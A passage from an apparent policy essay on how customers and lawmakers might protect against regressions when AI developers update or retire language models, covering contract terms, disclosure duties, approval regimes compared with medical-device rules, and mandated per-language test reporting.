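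A large customer could secure that access by contract. It could ask for six months' notice of retirement, a period when both models are available, and no change to a pinned version without warning. The contract could also require the developer to keep the old model running longer if the new one scores lower on the customer's tests by more than an agreed amount. The two sides would have to agree on the tests and the harness beforehand, or they would argue about both after a bad result.

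Developers have a fair reason to resist such terms, because keeping an old model running uses hardware that could serve a new one. They are more likely to agree for a bank that sends a million requests a day than for a ten-person firm. Contracts therefore give the least protection to small customers, who often can't afford to run their own tests.

### Should the law require more?

The case for mandatory rules is that the developer already has the missing results and can publish them once for everyone. Otherwise, thousands of customers would have to look for the same regressions separately. A developer that publishes its regressions voluntarily also looks worse than a rival that doesn't, and a rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage.

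Requiring approval of every update would be a mistake for most uses. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that European manufacturers often keep their AI models static after they go on sale because of the paperwork and expense of reassessment. New language models arrive every few months, so even an eight-week wait for approval would leave customers on an inferior model for much of the year. The European Commission has proposed allowing change plans like the FDA's for medical devices, but these help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee.

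A duty to disclose would slow releases much less, but companies could comply while revealing little. They could bury a regression in a 300-page system card or decide that an update with embarrassing results isn't substantial. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law doesn't define "substantially" modifying a model. The gaps in public documents on medical devices are also a reason for caution, because the regulator there had far more power over manufacturers than any state has over AI developers.

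A requirement to publish every test result could make the evidence worse. A developer that suspects its candidate model is bad at Spanish could avoid reporting a loss simply by not running a Spanish test. The law would therefore have to name some results that developers must produce. But a fixed list of benchmarks would soon be out of date. OpenAI, for example, changed its programming benchmark twice in 2026.

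Requiring developers to repeat the incumbent's launch tests on the candidate would keep the list more current. Legislators could also build on SB 53, which already requires developers to report the languages a model supports. If the report also had to give both models' scores in each language, with error margins, a developer could still choose the test but couldn't use an average to hide the loss in Spanish.

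Mandatory stopping rules are easier to justify where a bad update harms people who had no say in choosing the model, such as patients. A company that uses a model to draft its own marketing can set its own limit if it knows what got worse. The answer is less clear for an insurer, because a wrongly refused claim hurts the policyholder first, and the insurer may not notice the error or may save money because of it.
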